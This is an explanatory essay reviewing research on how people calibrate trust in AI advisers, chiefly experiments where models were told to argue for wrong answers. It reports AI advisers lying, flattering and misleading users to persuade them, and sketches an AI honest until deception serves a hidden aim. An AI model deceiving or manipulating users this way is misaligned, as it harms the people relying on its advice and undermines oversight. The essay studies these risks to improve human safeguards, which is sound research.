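Labels and notices tell people about an adviser in general terms. People can also notice from experience that an adviser is often wrong, and rely on it less. If they did this well, a faulty AI would lose influence over its users whether or not the law required a label.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. They call it overtrust when a person trusts the machine more than its capabilities justify, and distrust when the person trusts it less. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers that could have helped them, and rejected them.

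Trust can be right on average and still be wrong in most individual cases, so Lee and See add the terms resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in capability between systems. Someone who trusts every chatbot equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely a person's trust follows a system's particular functions, or changes in its performance over time. A user who trusts a chatbot to summarise a report but not to add up a column of figures has more specific trust than one who thinks the chatbot is good in general.

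### The safety argument

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that bad advice does harm only if it persuades someone. A faulty or deceptive AI should therefore do less damage if its users notice and stop relying on it. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, notes that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures.

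For this defence to work, four things have to happen:

1. Users come across evidence that the AI is unreliable.
2. They conclude that the adviser is unreliable, and not merely that one answer was wrong.
3. They rely on it less.
4. Their decisions improve as a result.

The argument applies only to advice. An autopilot, or an AI agent that acts without asking, does not have to persuade anyone.

### How reliance affects accuracy

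The fourth step does not follow automatically from the third, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the judge and the adviser disagree. One of them must be right, so the judge's final accuracy is:

final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here *p* is the adviser's accuracy on these questions, *a* is how often the judge follows correct advice, and *b* is how often the judge follows wrong advice. The first term covers cases where the adviser is right and the judge switches, and the second covers cases where the adviser is wrong and the judge keeps their own answer.

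All the judges were right before they received the advice. If the adviser is always wrong (p = 0) and they follow it 48% of the time (b = 0.48), their accuracy falls by 48 percentage points, to 0.52.

Relying less on an adviser helps only if the adviser is bad. Suppose judges cannot tell right advice from wrong and follow both 80% of the time, and a warning cuts this to 60%. If the adviser is right in 10% of disagreements, the warning raises accuracy from 26% to 42%. If the adviser is right in 90% of them, it lowers accuracy from 74% to 58%. To help with good and bad advisers alike, a warning would have to make judges follow wrong advice less often without making them follow right advice less often.

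*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced measures that separate these two rates. Relative AI reliance, *a*, is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance, 1 − *b*, is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. The older measure of overreliance counts final answers that match wrong advice, whatever people answered first.

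Researchers have not settled on one approach. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the older approach and ten the newer one. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, which alone cannot show whether people recognised bad advice or happened to have a good adviser.

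### Four experiments with an AI that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from an adviser's track record. In each of their four experiments, people first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls).

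They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a "mixed" one twice, and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

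In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, where their confidence averaged only 21%, they switched to the helpful adviser's answer 95% of the time, the mixed adviser's 80% and the unhelpful adviser's 61%. They had learned something from the feedback, but most still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Even the 61% is higher than the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect from chance switching by people this unsure.

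The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students and no feedback. The rates were 90% for the helpful adviser, 88% for the mixed one and 89% for the unhelpful one. Rates this high could hardly have risen in response to a good record, but a bad record could have lowered them substantially and did not.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. Persuasion was also harder because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a bare hint, a single message that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how often people switched to the wrong answer in the fifth round.

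| Form of advice | Feedback | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the helpful model far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful model slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is around 20 points, so the true gap without feedback could favour the helpful model by up to 10 points, far less than the 46 points found with feedback.

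The 48% in the table is the case worked out above, in which everyone began with the right answer and accuracy fell to 52%. The 67% is more worrying because these people had based their trust on the adviser's perfect record, and as a result only a third of them kept a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An AI that was honest until it had a reason to mislead would benefit from users having learned from experience to trust it.

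An adviser's record also mattered when it gave only bare hints, so people do not need rapport with an adviser to learn from its record. They may learn how often its answers are right, as they would with a weather forecast. The record's effect on switching was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations, although its effect on confidence was slightly larger for conversations.

### Human advisers

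The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and the researchers told both which answer to defend. American adults took part online, and 263 of them received advice, always with feedback. Across all five rounds, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

A good record made only GPT-5 more persuasive. In the last round, people switched to its answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier rounds and 55% if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that the human advisers often explained right answers badly. When defending the right answer, they made false statements, such as a claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

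GPT-5's advantage is not a source effect. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and about half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI. They switched about as often as those who thought it was human (the two rates were 51% and 47%). GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones.

When people disagreed with GPT-5 in the first conversation, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary of the AI at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In these experiments, people mostly started with high trust and lost it when feedback showed them mistakes, so a new AI system may not need a good reputation to be influential.

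### Why people did not learn without feedback

People noticed some evidence of unreliability on their own. After the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also resisted many false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when people without feedback disagreed with the model, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong.

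Participants did not carry this resistance over to the next question, so the second step of the safety argument failed. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

People can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice. In the first experiment, people who had received feedback rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them followed it anyway. Similarly, warnings about flattery lowered trust in a chatbot without clearly lowering its influence.

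Jones and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people learned how good an adviser was without feedback. The adviser estimated the dates of historical events, and some wrong dates, such as 1450 for the US constitution, would show that an adviser was unreliable. Advice on a choice between two answers gives no such clue, and a chatbot can make the wrong answer sound reasonable.

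In these experiments, participants had five short conversations in one sitting, could not look anything up, and received no extra payment for correct answers. People with more at stake might be more careful, but payment is unlikely to solve the problem completely. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers chose obscure questions about films because the AI was likely to invent answers. Access to the AI made people less willing to admit that they did not know, even when its advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

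### Being persuaded by arguments and detecting false ones

The third experiment shows that a large content effect is not evidence that people weigh advice on its merits. Everyone started with the right answer to the last question, and the adviser always backed a wrong one. Conversations changed 42% of people's answers and bare hints changed 17%, so the arguments had a large effect and made people less accurate.

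To show that people can detect false arguments, researchers must find that people follow right advice more often than wrong advice when the advisers have the same record. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements that met this condition. The AI models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If an adviser were right in half of the disagreements, people persuaded at these rates would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they always followed or always ignored the adviser.

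Even this small advantage for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. It was about 1 point when they were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. But people were that confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and the truth had almost no advantage when people were unsure.

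Part of the advantage of true claims over false ones came from the AI's behaviour rather than people's judgement. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes stopped arguing for a false claim and gave the right answer. Without these conversations, the pooled difference between true and false claims just missed statistical significance.

Human advisers benefited more clearly than GPT-5 from being right. In the last round of the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that stronger persuaders may depend less on being right, although the gap between right and wrong advice was not significantly larger for humans than for GPT-5.

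Flattery and misleading statements were both associated with success for AI persuaders. Flattery in the opening message predicted success even after controlling for how the participant had begun the conversation. These tactics were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the success. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder, which is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model.

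### Telling a mistake from a deception

After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the unhelpful adviser, the average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructions. Participants knew that something was wrong but could not tell which explanation was correct. The researchers had told the model to mislead them.

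The two explanations call for different responses. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine: its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Feedback on right and wrong answers is mainly evidence about performance. If a shopping assistant is bad at arithmetic, a customer can check its sums and rely on it for other things. But its recommendations may be misleading even when its arithmetic is perfect, because a retailer has told it to promote certain products, and a customer who mistakes this for a performance problem will check the wrong things.

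When the adviser in an experiment lies on every question, detection is also easier than it might be in practice. An AI with a hidden aim could be accurate on almost everything and mislead people only on questions that affected its aim. This may be why disclosing a chatbot's intent, which tells people its purpose directly, was more effective than disclosing its identity.

### Attempts to improve reliance

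Researchers have tried to help people rely on AI more selectively, with mixed results. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reviewed about 50 papers for Microsoft and warned that these attempts can increase overreliance.

One approach is to tell people how accurate the system is. Stated quality strongly affects how people use numerical estimates, and Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate. An accuracy figure gives people *p*, so it can stop them from relying on a bad system, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Someone who knows only that an AI is right in 90% of disagreements should follow it every time and accept being wrong in the other 10%.

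Showing how uncertain the AI is about each answer could fill this gap. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from an OpenAI model, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either a single uncertainty score for each answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, highlighting on uncertain words, or no uncertainty information.

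None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because the checking seemed to have been done already. A system's wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

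The scores are also unreliable. If a question has four possible answers and only one is right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request could change a model's confidence in the same answer enough to alter a decision based on it. It recommends using low confidence as a reason to check an answer elsewhere, but not treating high confidence as evidence of truth.

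Another approach is to have people think before they see the advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested this with 130 people and two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. People got 33% of the answers right without AI, 49% when they could consult ChatGPT from the start, and 67% when the researchers invited them to answer alone before consulting it.

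This experiment could not test whether thinking first helps people resist wrong advice, because ChatGPT's answers were always correct. People who had tried the puzzles alone asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as those who could consult it immediately. The improvement may therefore have come from using the AI more, which would have done harm if its answers had been wrong. The estimated gap between the two AI groups is also imprecise, at 18 points with a margin of error of about 16.

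Raees and Papangelis list this kind of "cognitive forcing" among the interventions that helped people rely on AI appropriately, along with second opinions. They list displays of the AI's uncertainty and several kinds of explanation among those that had no effect. However, 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. A related review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), adds that getting people to engage with advice has a drawback. Someone who asks a chatbot for help to save time may not welcome a tool that makes them do the work first.

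*To rely or not to rely?* (2025) compared three interventions. Its 400 participants answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate, as would be expected if people became more sceptical of right and wrong advice alike. In some cases, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

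### Relying on users, on better models or on checks

The best argument for calibration as a safeguard is that it does not require anyone to foresee what will go wrong. Developers can correct only the faults they know about and want to correct, but a user may notice a new one. Feedback also worked in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. After people had seen an AI fail four times, it persuaded only 21% of them when it argued against a belief they held confidently.

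But people need prompt, clear feedback to learn how much to trust an adviser, and many kinds of advice never provide it. A programmer finds out within seconds whether AI-written code runs, but may not find out for years that it contains a security flaw. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot will never know how the alternative would have turned out.

Individual users also see too few errors to learn about rare ones. If 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, someone who checks five at random has a 23% chance of finding an error, and would have to check 59 to raise that chance to 95%. A company or a regulator can check thousands of answers and publish the result, so that users don't each have to learn from their own mistakes.

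Improving the AI protects even people who never question it. Suppose again that an adviser is right in 90% of disagreements and that people follow it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, which gives a final accuracy of 74%. Here is what three changes would do:

| Change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| People follow all advice 60% of the time | 58% |
| The adviser is right in 95% of disagreements | 77% |
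| People look up the right answer in a fifth of disagreements | 79% |

These figures depend on the numbers chosen, and the last figure assumes that looking things up always works. General scepticism would do much better with a very inaccurate adviser. But most people choose an AI because it is usually right, and in that case general scepticism is a poor defence against its occasional errors.

Better models would not fully solve the problem either, because a more capable model can also be better at following bad instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to defend a false answer, it admitted the truth in 4.6% of conversations about the questions also used in the fourth experiment. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. Developers could train models to refuse such instructions, although these instructions said that the participants had consented to being deceived. Users would still depend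 on the choices of the developer and of any company that adapts the model.

Independent checks are useful because they do not depend on how much anyone trusts the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have avoided this by looking the cases up, even if their trust in the model was poorly calibrated. Checks can also come from other people. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied the effect of showing people a second opinion from human peers alongside the AI's recommendation.

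Checking advice also gives people the feedback they need to calibrate their trust, so the two safeguards can support each other or fail together. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people who let AI do their thinking will lose the skills they need to judge it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested one remedy with people who practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. Metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about their own learning, led them to hand less of the work to the assistant.

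Even perfectly calibrated reliance is only a means to better decisions. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that judging medical AI by whether doctors trust and rely on it appropriately may mislead researchers. For some advice, such as whether to leave a partner, there is no answer to look up and no feedback that could settle who was right. Users have little to calibrate their trust against, so they depend mostly on how the developer made the AI behave.
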